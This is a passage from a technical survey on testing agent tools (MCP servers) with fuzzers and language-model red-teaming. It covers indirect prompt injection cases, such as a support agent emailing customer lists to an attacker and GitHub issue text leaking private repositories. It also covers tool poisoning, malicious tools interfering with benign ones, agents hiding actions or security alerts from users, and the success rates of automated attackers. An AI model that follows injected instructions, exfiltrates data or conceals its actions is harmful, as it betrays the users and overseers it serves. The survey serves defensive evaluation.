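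The argument appears in a bachelor's thesis about a new grammar fuzzer for Python, Lua and JavaScript interpreters. The fuzzer found no new vulnerabilities when run for up to 24 hours per interpreter on one workstation. Qiu attributes this to the short running time and a design problem that made the fuzzer discard much of its own work. Qiu did not test a model on the same interpreters, so the thesis offers little evidence for its displacement argument. Qiu also concludes that the two methods are complementary, since fuzzers can direct models to unusual code and try inputs more efficiently than a model could.

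Kilian and Ingram defend fuzzing mainly on cost and reliability. They say that code-scanning agents often produce many false reports, and that continuously scanning large projects with the best models is too expensive for most maintainers. Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz, has an interest in the argument, but Anthropic's figures support the point about cost. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. At that price, one pass over 1,000 projects would cost about $10 million, and maintainers would have to repeat some of the work whenever the code changed. But most projects are smaller than FFmpeg, and cheaper models may be good enough for many of them.

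The published results suggest that models are taking over part of what fuzzers do. Models are now better at choosing where to look and at building inputs with complicated structure, which grammar fuzzers were designed to do. Vikram's results and the bugs found in V8 and FFmpeg also suggest this. But fuzzers still need far less computation to try large numbers of exact values, and most of the successful model-based searches still involved running the program under a sanitizer or similar check to confirm the bugs.

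Fuzzing also remains more useful for estimating residual risk, because it gives the tester a long series of trials to calculate that risk from, and a model's review does not. A tester could run the model repeatedly on programs with known bugs and measure how many it misses, as FuzzingBrain-Bench does, but the result would apply only to that model and to similar bugs.

### What carries over to tool code

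The Java results from the AI Cyber Challenge are probably a better guide to agent tools than the C results. Much of fuzzing's success in C comes from finding memory errors, which AddressSanitizer detects automatically. Most MCP servers that researchers have studied are written in Python or JavaScript, where such errors are much rarer. The important faults there are contract violations, which no general sanitizer can recognise, so a team cannot expect a near-zero false-positive rate from either fuzzers or language models.

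A tool's arguments are also usually short and have a published schema, while many of the competition's Java programs read complicated files. A fuzzer for tools will therefore have less trouble getting past the format checks, though it may still get stuck on a missing password or an invalid identifier.

Agent tools shift the cost comparison towards models. Many tools are a few hundred lines long, and a model can read one for far less than the cost of searching FFmpeg. Fuzzing a tool is slower than fuzzing a video decoder, because each call may use a disk or an outside service. ToFu ran at about 3% of the speed of Böhme's fuzzer on an image library. Fuzzing still has an advantage when a failure depends on an exact value, such as an unusual path that gets past a filter.

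As with FFmpeg, high code coverage gives little reassurance that a tool works correctly. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compared OSS-Fuzz with a model-based system called LISA, giving each three hours on several libraries. LISA covered more code in most of them. OSS-Fuzz covered more in SQLite and an image library, which contain a lot of code for rejecting malformed input, but this extra coverage rarely led to bugs in the software's intended behavior. A fuzzer that sends a tool thousands of invalid calls could likewise cover much of its code without ever testing whether a valid call does what it should.

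An MCP server may change after a user has approved it. The competition's results on code changes suggest that a model could review each new version for faults that the change introduced. Such a review requires access to the source code, which users of a remote server usually do not have.

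## Attacks made entirely of valid tool calls

Suppose a company's support agent has tools for reading tickets, exporting customer records and sending email. A user asks it to summarise the day's tickets. One ticket contains text an attacker wrote for the agent, and the agent responds by emailing the customer list to an address in the ticket. Every message follows the protocol, every argument fits its schema, the user's account has permission for every call, and the tools work as described. A fuzzer could test the server and all three tools thoroughly without finding a bug.

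### Why checking the call is not enough

Suppose the user had asked the agent to send the list to a partner at that same address. The same email call with the same arguments would then be correct. An oracle that checks only the call gets the same input in both sessions, so it must return the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. More test inputs or a stricter schema would not fix this.

To tell the sessions apart, the oracle needs both the user's request and the source of the address. The source alone is not enough. A user might tell the agent to do whatever a ticket asks, knowing that it comes from a partner who is entitled to the list. If another user had asked only for a summary of that ticket, the same calls with the same results would be a serious failure.

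An MCP server normally receives neither the user's request nor any sign that hostile text prompted a call. Testers can have both pieces of information because they write the request and plant the hostile text themselves, but the test then has to include the agent's model. An interface fuzzer leaves the model out and sends the calls itself, so there is no user request to judge them against.

Studies of server code can have the same gap. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 222 MCP servers and found at least one known type of weakness in 86% of them. Its threat model excludes the effects of prompt injection on the language model, so the other 14% could still be used in an attack like the one on the support agent.

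### Hostile text in results and descriptions

Any tool that returns text written by outsiders can deliver an indirect prompt injection. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server. The company planted text in an issue, a public message to a project's developers. An agent asked to look through the issues then copied information from the user's private projects into a public one. GitHub's server worked as designed, and the user's own access token authorised the calls.

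Testers can check whether a tool might deliver such text without running it. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) presents a method in which a language model reads a tool's description and judges, among other things, whether an attacker could control what the tool returns. Using GPT-5.4, the method identified 94 of 95 tools with confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 80 for a simpler, single-prompt version. These figures don't show how many safe tools the method would also flag, but its results could help red teamers decide where to plant their text.

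Hostile text can also arrive in a tool's description, before the agent calls any tool. In April 2025 Invariant Labs warned that a malicious server could hide instructions there, an attack known as tool poisoning. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line*, from the same month, showed that the attack can work without the agent calling the malicious tool, because the tool's description can change how the agent uses other tools.

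This weakens two of MCP's protections. MCP lets users confirm or refuse each call, but by then the hostile description is already in the model's input. It also prevents servers from exchanging messages directly, but the model can follow one server's instructions using another server's tools.

Crude tool poisoning seems to be rare among published servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched code from 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry for wording typical of such attacks and found no cases. The study's upper bound of 0.027% of servers is too low, because the search covered only the tool descriptions that Kraishan's program could extract, which came from 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. For those repositories, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.07%, but this assumes the search would detect every case, and it could miss reworded or disguised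 instructions.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool can also be harmless when the user approves it and become dangerous later. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers. About 41% had at least one silent change, such as a rewritten description under the same identifiers, and 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping their name. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine, but the protocol does not notify users who have already installed the server, so they cannot tell a migration from a takeover. The registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so the study could not count changes to the tools themselves.

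A program can detect exactly when a tool's description changes, and Trail of Bits recommends that clients store each description and alert someone if it does. The alert doesn't show whether the new description is harmful, and the operator of a remote server can change the code without changing the description. A month-old fuzzing result for such a server may therefore apply to code that no longer runs.

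### One tool interfering with another

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had a malicious tool among their benign ones. The malicious tool's description offers a service related to another tool, such as preparing that tool's input. An agent that needs the benign tool will then often call the malicious one just before or after it, which lets the malicious tool collect data from the task or corrupt the benign tool's results.

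A program called Chord creates a malicious tool for a chosen target tool and gives both to a test agent. In tests on 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used agent frameworks, the malicious tool inserted itself into the agent's work for at least 75% of the targets. Among those targets, it could collect data for 72% and corrupt results for 68%, each roughly half of all 66 tools.

The weakness appears only when an agent has both tools, so these figures do not mean that the target tools contain bugs. Fuzzing a target might correctly show that its code is sound. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) proposes a defence that isolates tools from one another to limit this kind of influence.

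### Descriptions that do not match the code

A tool's description can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. Shi and colleagues found mismatches between description and code in about one tool in ten. In one of their examples, a tool described as asking for approval before placing a financial order places it immediately. In another, a tool described as converting PDF files locally uploads them to an outside service. An agent could sensibly rely on either description and still cause harm. They found at least one mismatched tool on 35% of the servers, but 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches.

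Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, compared documentation with code for 10,240 servers. For about 14% of the servers, the documentation matched the code by less than 80% on the study's scale. One financial server's documentation omitted the functions that place and cancel orders. The researchers ran no agents, so they measured how often documentation is incomplete, not how often it misleads agents. They also relied on files such as a project's README, which the agent's model may never see. They ignored functions that the documentation describes but the code lacks, which was the most common mismatch in Shi and colleagues' data.

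### What scanners catch

MCP scanners are supposed to warn users about dangerous servers, but they miss most of these cases. Shi and colleagues tested two scanners on 197 tools with confirmed mismatches. One flagged 50 and the other 21, though neither was designed to find mismatches. Shi and colleagues' own method found 192 of the 197, or 97%, but the sample favoured it. The method had already flagged half of the tools they checked, compared with only 11% of all the tools it examined. Correcting for this lowers its detection rate to about 83%.

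Scanners also do poorly on deliberate attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. Invariant Labs' scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of these servers. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), Cisco's scanner, using only its text rules, flagged 15.9% of sessions with a tampered server and 16.3% of sessions without one, which is no better than chance. The scanner reads only the list of tools, so it misses reworded instructions and changes to the code.

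Chen and colleagues found that MCP scanners often contradict one another. Studies of agent skills, packages that add abilities to an agent, show more clearly how large such disagreements can be. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), at least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 entries in a skill registry. Of these, 82% were flagged by only one scanner and 1.3% by all three. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners examine different evidence, but a pass from all of them is not very reassuring. Among the cases reviewed for *After the Party* (2026), an estimated 24% of those that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag.

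### Rules about sequences and information flow

A program can detect some of these attacks by checking the whole session instead of one call at a time. A sequence rule restricts which calls may follow one another. After the GitHub demonstration, for example, Invariant Labs suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session. An information-flow rule labels data with its source and permitted recipients, then checks the labels whenever the agent acts.

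The support company could use a sequence rule that forbids emails to outside addresses once the agent has read a ticket, or a flow rule that allows customer records to go to an outside address only if the user supplied that address. The table shows how each rule applies to four sessions in which the agent reads a ticket and then makes the same email call.

| What the user asked for | Should the agent send the list? | Check of the call alone | Sequence rule | Flow rule |
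|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the list to an address the user gives | Yes | Allows | Blocks (wrong) | Allows |
| Summarise the ticket, which contains an attacker's text | No | Allows (wrong) | Blocks | Blocks |
| Do what the ticket asks; a partner wrote it | Yes | Allows | Blocks (wrong) | Blocks (wrong) |
| Do what the ticket asks; an attacker forged it | No | Allows (wrong) | Blocks | Blocks |

Both rules stop both attacks, but they also block legitimate work. The flow rule makes fewer mistakes because it uses what the user said, but it cannot distinguish a genuine ticket from a forged one.

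The flow rule is also harder to implement, because a model can rewrite anything it reads. A program that looks for exact copies of customer records will miss a paraphrase, but treating everything the model writes after reading a ticket as suspect will block much of the agent's useful work. False alarms matter less in testing than in daily use, since testers can choose tasks for which the rule gives the right answer.

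### Flow rules as a test oracle

In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) used rules of this kind to judge attacks on agents. They built three workflows, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, and specified what each had to protect. An attack succeeded if the log of tool calls showed protected data reaching the attacker, or an important action aimed at a target the attacker chose. The log also had to connect this outcome to the hostile input. Hao and Tan ignored the agent's own account because agents can leave out or misdescribe their calls.

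Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs:

| How the attack reached the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text in an image | 38.7% |
| Malicious server | 34.5% |
| Poisoned tool description | 22.6% |

Prompts that combined several attack routes or steps succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 36.5% for simpler ones. Hao and Tan suggest that longer attacks have more steps that can go wrong. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. Rates also vary with the attack. In an older study, *MCPXKIT* (2025), two kinds of misleading description each succeeded more than 70% of the time. Hao and Tan's oracle should stay useful for longer than their rates, because it checks the log and doesn't depend on a particular model.

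The experiment also showed why the log is necessary. Using tool schemas alone, Hao and Tan found none of the design faults they were looking for. When they added information such as which arguments name a recipient, their check flagged 21 of 24 cases, although only 12 contained a fault. Flagging all 24 would have been almost as accurate. None of this information could show whether data from one tool had reached another.

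Hao and Tan then strengthened the servers, for example by restricting where the tools could send data. In a small test with text in an image, the original agent sent its message to the attacker's chosen destination in all five runs. With the stronger server, it still read the image and sent a message each time, but never to the attacker. In the document workflow, however, the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 25%, even though a check of the code found no remaining faults. That test had only 36 runs, so chance may explain part of the increase, but the result is a reason to test the agent again after repairing a server.

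### Attacks outside these rules

False information can cause harm without breaking a flow rule. If a search tool returns a false price and the agent reports it to the user who asked, the information has still gone where it was supposed to go. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading results can leave an agent worse off than no results at all. Labels describing a result's source and reliability helped only modestly in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026).

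A tool can also misuse data that it needs for its work. A PDF converter needs the document, so a flow rule will let the agent send it, but the agent's log cannot show whether the server then uploads a copy elsewhere. Monitoring inside the server could expose the upload, but a tester usually cannot install it on a remote server that someone else runs. The malicious tools in *Les Dissonances* are similarly difficult to catch because they can provide the service they advertise while collecting or altering data.

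Some attacks produce no suspicious call. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker could poison a tool description with an instruction to hide security alerts from the user. A rule that checks the log for forbidden actions would find none. To catch this, a tester has to plant an alert and check that the agent reports it.

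## How well red-teaming models attack tool-using agents

Testing an agent against attacks made of valid calls requires hostile text. In studies from 2026, language models that wrote this text often succeeded against small open models. They succeeded much less often against the best commercial models, but seldom failed completely.

### The loop and AgentDojo

A red-teaming model revises its attack text after each run of the agent. In most published systems, a judge, usually another language model, scores how close the run came to the attacker's goal. The red-teaming model receives this score and a record of what the agent did.

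The judge guides the search, but an ordinary program can decide whether an attack succeeded, as in AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the workplace chat program Slack. Each of its more than 900 test cases pairs a user's task with an action that an attacker wants, and marks the places where an outsider could plausibly have written text. After each run, a program checks the simulated environment, for example for whether a forbidden email was sent, so an agent that promises to send the email but never does so doesn't fail the test.

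### Model-written attacks and token-level search

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used AgentDojo to compare two ways of producing attacks. They paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four settings, for a total of 80 pairs. In one method, GPT-5 wrote the hostile text and the smaller GPT-5-mini acted as judge. The other method, token-level search, needs access to the target model's weights. It repeatedly swaps tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to comply, which produces mostly gibberish.

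The researchers ran four independent searches with each method and tried every resulting attack six times. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, for one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Model-written, for many tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| Token-level search, for one task | 23.0% | under 1% |
| Token-level search, for many tasks | 24.1% | under 1% |

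The token-level results for GPT-5 come from attacks developed on open models, because GPT-5's weights are not public.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the model-written attacks worked about twice as often as those from token-level search, although the attacking model never saw the weights. A search for a single task took about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for token-level search on the same kind of processor. Attacks written for many tasks did as well as tailored ones, so an attacker may not need to know exactly what the user will ask. On GPT-5, however, the general attacks never worked in the travel setting, which the researchers had left out of the search.

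The general attacks on GPT-5 had an average success rate of only 4.7%, but they broke 30% of the pairs at least once in four attempts. Four single runs at 4.7% could break at most 18.8% of the pairs, so an "attempt" here must mean a whole search, after which the resulting attack was tried six times. The tailored attacks had almost the same average rate but broke only about 14% of the pairs, because their successes were concentrated on fewer pairs. A red-team report therefore needs to define an attempt so that readers can compare its figures with those in other reports.

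To test whether token-level search benefits from using information about the model, Hofer and colleagues replaced its calculated swaps with random ones on the Slack and workspace tasks. Attacks made with random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with about 25% for calculated swaps. This result favours proposing changes blindly, as fuzzing does, but the search still scored the changes and kept the best, which makes it closer to coverage-guided fuzzing. Model-written attacks did better than token-level search in most settings, with the workspace tasks as the main exception.

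The choice of tasks also had a large effect on success rates. A plain instruction written without any search worked about 25% of the time on Slack tasks and 20% on banking tasks, but almost never in the other two settings. The best model-written attacks reached about 67% on Slack. An average over all four settings partly reflects how many easy cases the tester included, so a company that deploys a mail agent should look for the results on mail tasks.

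### Errors by the model judge

GPT-5-mini, the judge in these experiments, caught every attack that succeeded, but it also declared many successes that never happened:

| | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared successes that were real | 52.3% | 29.4% |
| All verdicts that were correct | 53.1% | 85.9% |
| Cases in which the judge declared success | about 98% | about 20% |
| Cases in which the attack succeeded | about 51% | about 6% |

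The last two rows can be calculated from the first two, given that the judge missed no real success. On Qwen3-4B, the judge declared success almost every time, so its verdicts provided hardly any information. On GPT-5, 85.9% of its verdicts were correct, mainly because most attacks failed and it recognised most of those failures. A red team that relied on this judge would have reported a 20% success rate against GPT-5 instead of 6%.

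The false alarms occurred partly because the judge scored the agent's first response, and an agent may agree to a forbidden action and then fail to carry it out. AgentDojo's programs corrected these errors in the published success rates, but the attacking model's search still relied on the judge's scores, which often indicated progress when there was none. With a better judge, the model might have found more working attacks.

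Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, used the agent's actions as a signal. For each attacker goal, they wrote a sequence of tool calls that would achieve it, then measured how far the agent got through the sequence. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, their system had a success rate of 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the best other automatic method. The system also trains its attacking model, so the new signal may not explain all of the gain. Like other checks on tool calls, the signal misses attacks that don't involve any.

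### Weak attackers and weak agents

A low success rate can mean that the agent is robust or that the attacker is poor. Hofer and colleagues showed how large this second effect can be by repeating their model-written attacks with GPT-5-mini as the attacker:

| Target and type of attack | GPT-5-mini attacks | GPT-5 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, many tasks | 10.7% | 45.2% |
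| GPT-5, one task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, many tasks | 0.4% | 4.7% |

A tester using the smaller attacker would have concluded that a general attack almost never works against GPT-5, but the larger attacker succeeded about twelve times as often against the same agent.

Some attacking models also refuse to attack. When GPT-5-mini's searches found no working attack, they often ended with an empty text or a refusal. These cases made up about 47% of outcomes at first and 23% after the researchers changed their set-up. Sometimes GPT-5-mini wrote a text that warned the agent it was under attack. A simple log would record all of these as failed attacks, although they don't measure how well the agent resists attacks. A count of refusals therefore helps readers interpret any red-team report.

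The search method also matters. For model-written attacks, Hofer and colleagues used Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which follows several lines of attack at once and drops the least promising. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an adapted version used in the company's automated red team. In Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), *Agent Against Agent*, the original tree search succeeded in only 8% of cases against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent, an older benchmark, while the researchers' own system, PIMiner, succeeded in all of them within ten attempts. PIMiner keeps a library of what worked in earlier attacks, while tree search starts afresh for each case. The 8% comes from an earlier paper, so the conditions may have differed, but the gap is large enough that finding no successful attacks with tree search alone is weak evidence that an agent is secure.

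An agent can also score well because it is incompetent. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, the small open model Gemma3-4B resisted token-level search better than Qwen3-4B, but it was also worse at ordinary tasks. Zhu and Yang likewise warn that a weak agent's low measured risk may only reflect its limited ability to carry out any task. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) checked for this in *AUTOPI*, their study of a red-teaming system of the same name, by giving the agent each forbidden task directly, as if the user had asked for it, up to 50 times. If the agent never completes a task even then, failing to complete it for an attacker is not evidence that the agent resisted the attack.

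### Human attackers and GPT-Red

A large public competition, run by the AI security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes, provides a human baseline. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent both take a harmful action and leave any sign of it out of its final reply. Programs checked the actions, and a language model scored the replies.

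Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

The number of successful attacks in the competition grew steadily, whereas new discoveries become rarer during a long fuzzing run. But a fuzzer's operator usually counts distinct behaviours or bugs, while the competition counted every successful text that was not an exact copy. The steady growth therefore shows that competitors could keep breaking the models, but not that they kept finding new weaknesses. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

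Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much. But the bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the competitors. PIMiner broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its first attempt in 28.6% of test scenarios from the same competition, while people succeeded in about 1% of attempts. The comparison favours PIMiner because it had trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and because the human figure includes beginners and people trying out ideas.

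Human competitors, however, did better than PIMiner against Claude Opus 4.5. PIMiner broke the model in only one of 21 scenarios, with up to ten attempts at each. The competitors broke it in about a third of the scenarios, using about 12,000 attempts, or more than 300 per scenario. A team that ran only the ten-attempt test would have missed most of what the competitors found.

OpenAI used scenarios from this competition to evaluate GPT-Red, an attacking model that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues introduced in *GPT-Red* (July 2026). OpenAI trained it by self-play against a group of defending models that learn at the same time. The attacker is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, and a defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks. It can usually change only one tool result or a few unprotected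 files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break this rule. The training used about as much computing power as the final training stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

To compare models with people, the researchers replaced the competitors' texts in the scenarios with ones written by models and tested these on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, with no special training and only one attempt, did about as well as the human average. It did better when it could try out attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did best. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cancelling another customer's order.

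Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. Their comparison also uses average success rates, and a few skilled competitors had a disproportionate effect on the competition's results, so beating the average person is easier than beating the best. The developer is reporting on its own system. Damianakis and Psounis looked for public code and found none, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

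OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any earlier model in the comparison. The test left out the protections that OpenAI adds around its models, so the complete system should be harder to break. But an equally strong attacker that GPT-5.6 had not trained against might succeed more often. GPT-5.6 resisted less often on other attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, including some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. Its resistance rates there ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though some grading errors lower these scores.

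### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many published defences have been tested only against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each of twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences. Hofer and colleagues report that the gradient-based attacks in the Nasr study were the least effective, which agrees with their own results.

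Adaptation doesn't always make such a difference. SecurityWeek reported that adapting the attacks raised their success rate against defences for Gemini 2.0 in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, the fixed attacks had already succeeded at least as often, but a tester could only have learned this by trying the adaptive ones.

Results for GPT-5.6 show the same gap on a smaller scale. None of the competition's human-written attacks worked when OpenAI replayed them, but OpenAI puts the success rate of GPT-Red's new attacks below 4% but above zero. Replaying old attacks is still worthwhile as a regression test, which checks that a known fault has not returned, though it can't show how the agent would respond to new attacks.

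Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this limit in their test of three defences that control what an agent may do. They took one successful attack from each of 351 scenarios and replayed it once, unchanged, with each defence in place. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked. They call these rates lower bounds because AutoPI could not adapt to the defences. The defences also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. A test report should include this drop, since an agent that refuses most requests will also resist most attacks.

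### Success rate and coverage

A red team can achieve a high success rate by repeating one trick. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a catalogue of 34 techniques for writing injections. They measure how varied the successful attacks are by technique coverage, the share of these techniques that produced at least one successful attack. AutoPI tries every technique in the catalogue in turn and then revises the attempts that failed.

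AutoPI was compared with other attackers on AgentDojo, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the agent. *Climbing the Hill* is an attacker that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning.

| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | 41 | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, revising one standard attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
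| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, trying the whole catalogue | 529 | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
| The standard attack alone | 1 | 10.4% | 5 of 34 |

The researchers set the number of attempts so that no attacker used more computing than AutoPI's full search, including any training. An attempt by PIMiner uses about 24 times as much computing as one by AutoPI, so comparing them at equal numbers of attempts would have been misleading. The coverage figures for *Climbing the Hill* and PIMiner come from longer runs of 100 attempts per scenario.

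The attacker with the highest success rate covered only 21 techniques, and over 99% of its successes shared one technique. AutoPI's full search broke about half as many scenarios but covered nearly the whole catalogue. *Climbing the Hill* is therefore the better test of how often an attacker gets through, while AutoPI's full search is more informative about which weaknesses remain.

AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it writes its attacks from the same catalogue that defines coverage. To allow for this, Damianakis and Psounis had another model label every successful text with the attacker's identity hidden. They also compared equal numbers of successes from each attacker, which cut AutoPI's lead over PIMiner to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that ignores the catalogue, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios. AutoPI's attacks are probably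 more varied than most, but by less than the table suggests.

Other teams have seen attackers settle on a few styles. In early trials of GPT-Red, training against a single defender often produced an attacker with a narrow set of strategies, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoRedClaw* that an unguided model tends to write similar scenarios and attacks round after round. Their system keeps a summary of what it has tried and steers the model towards combinations it has neglected. Fuzzers use code coverage for the same purpose, but there is no agreed equivalent for the ways text can mislead a model, and a catalogue covers only the techniques that someone has thought to list.

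Damianakis and Psounis describe a test from Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 in which a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. When restricted to a single technique, the attacker succeeded in 64%. A perfect attacker would not do better under this restriction, so the general attacker was not making full use of a technique it already had available.

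Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can also make it more vulnerable to other kinds. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment by He and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A developer who uses a red team's attacks to harden an agent should therefore test it with attacks from a different source.

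Coverage is not very informative when almost every attack fails. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the standard attack alone broke four of 97 scenarios. PIMiner and *Climbing the Hill* each broke five, and AutoPI broke six, using up to several hundred attempts per scenario. These results suggest Claude Haiku 5.5 resists attacks far better than the open model. But AutoPI and PIMiner relied on Qwen3.6-35B to write their attacks, and *Climbing the Hill* used an even smaller model. Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger attacking model might have broken more scenarios.

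### Transfer between models and the age of a result

Token-level attacks developed on an open model work poorly on commercial models, which limits how much money testers can save by developing attacks on a cheaper model. When Hofer and colleagues took attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on larger Qwen models, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 36% of the time. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate was below 2%.

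Human-written attacks transferred mainly from strong models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and ran them on every model. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A set of attacks collected from weak models is therefore a poor test of a strong one. Competitors could adapt a successful attack for use on other models, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

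General attack methods seem to transfer to new targets better than finished attack texts do. PIMiner built its library by attacking four GPT and Claude models. It then broke Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had never attacked before, in 76.2% of the competition's test scenarios within ten attempts. So a new target needs a new search, but the attacking model can reuse methods from earlier targets.

The same problem arises when a developer replaces a model with a newer version. On the competition's selected attacks, the success rate was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. Settings can matter too, as Kimi K2 failed 35% of the time when it answered directly and 30% when it reasoned first. An update can also make an agent less safe. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes early versions that had learned to spot hostile instructions in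 tool results but, as a side effect, became more likely to follow such instructions in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, show steady progress overall in resisting prompt injection. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 more robust to it than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reported, in the card for Claude Mythos 5, that the model had the best result at the time on an external benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic tested the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, for injection robustness too, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its card, notes a further improvement.

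These reports are useful for comparing a model with its predecessor, but less useful for tracking progress over several years. Part of the evidence for Claude Sonnet 5 came from a new benchmark, and old benchmarks become less useful as models learn to resist the attacks in them. Developers also use different attackers and count attempts differently, so OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's or Google's.

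A model's result may not hold for every agent built on that model. Li and colleagues ran four leading models in seven agent programs that keep instructions, memories and added skills between sessions. Most combinations failed more than half of the 330 tests. The tests came from a generator that kept only cases that had passed a trial run, and in some of them the hostile instructions were already in the agent's saved files, so the failure rates do not estimate everyday risk. The results still show that a good score in a system card is no substitute for testing the complete agent, with its own tools and stored files.

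## Methods that combine models with fuzzing

A fuzzer that calls `save_attachment` directly may find a value of `folder` that makes the tool write outside the permitted folder. This proves that the tool has a fault, but not that anyone could exploit it through the mail agent, because the agent's model chooses the arguments and might pick another tool, correct the odd path or refuse. A red team tests those choices, but its attacks may never reach the faulty code. Several methods published since 2025 search for a request that leads an agent to a fault. Others apply fuzzing search methods to hostile text or to an agent's memory.

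### Who writes the input, what guides the search and who judges

VIPER-MCP and ToFu look for faults in MCP tools, while ToolFuzz looks for tools that agents cannot use correctly. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan et al., 2026) looks for faults that appear when an agent uses several tools in a row. *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu et al., 2025) searches for injected text that succeeds in attacking an agent. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang et al., 2026) uses a program called U-Fuzz to test how agents use stored memories. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tests the frameworks developers use to build agents.

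| Method | Who writes the input | What guides the search | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | A model writes starting arguments and a fuzzer varies them | Code coverage | Prepared program checks |
| ToolFuzz | A model writes user requests | The tool's code, where the fuzzer can see it | A program for errors, a model for wrong answers |
| VIPER-MCP | A model writes requests | A model's score for how close the last attempt came | A model, using records from the server |
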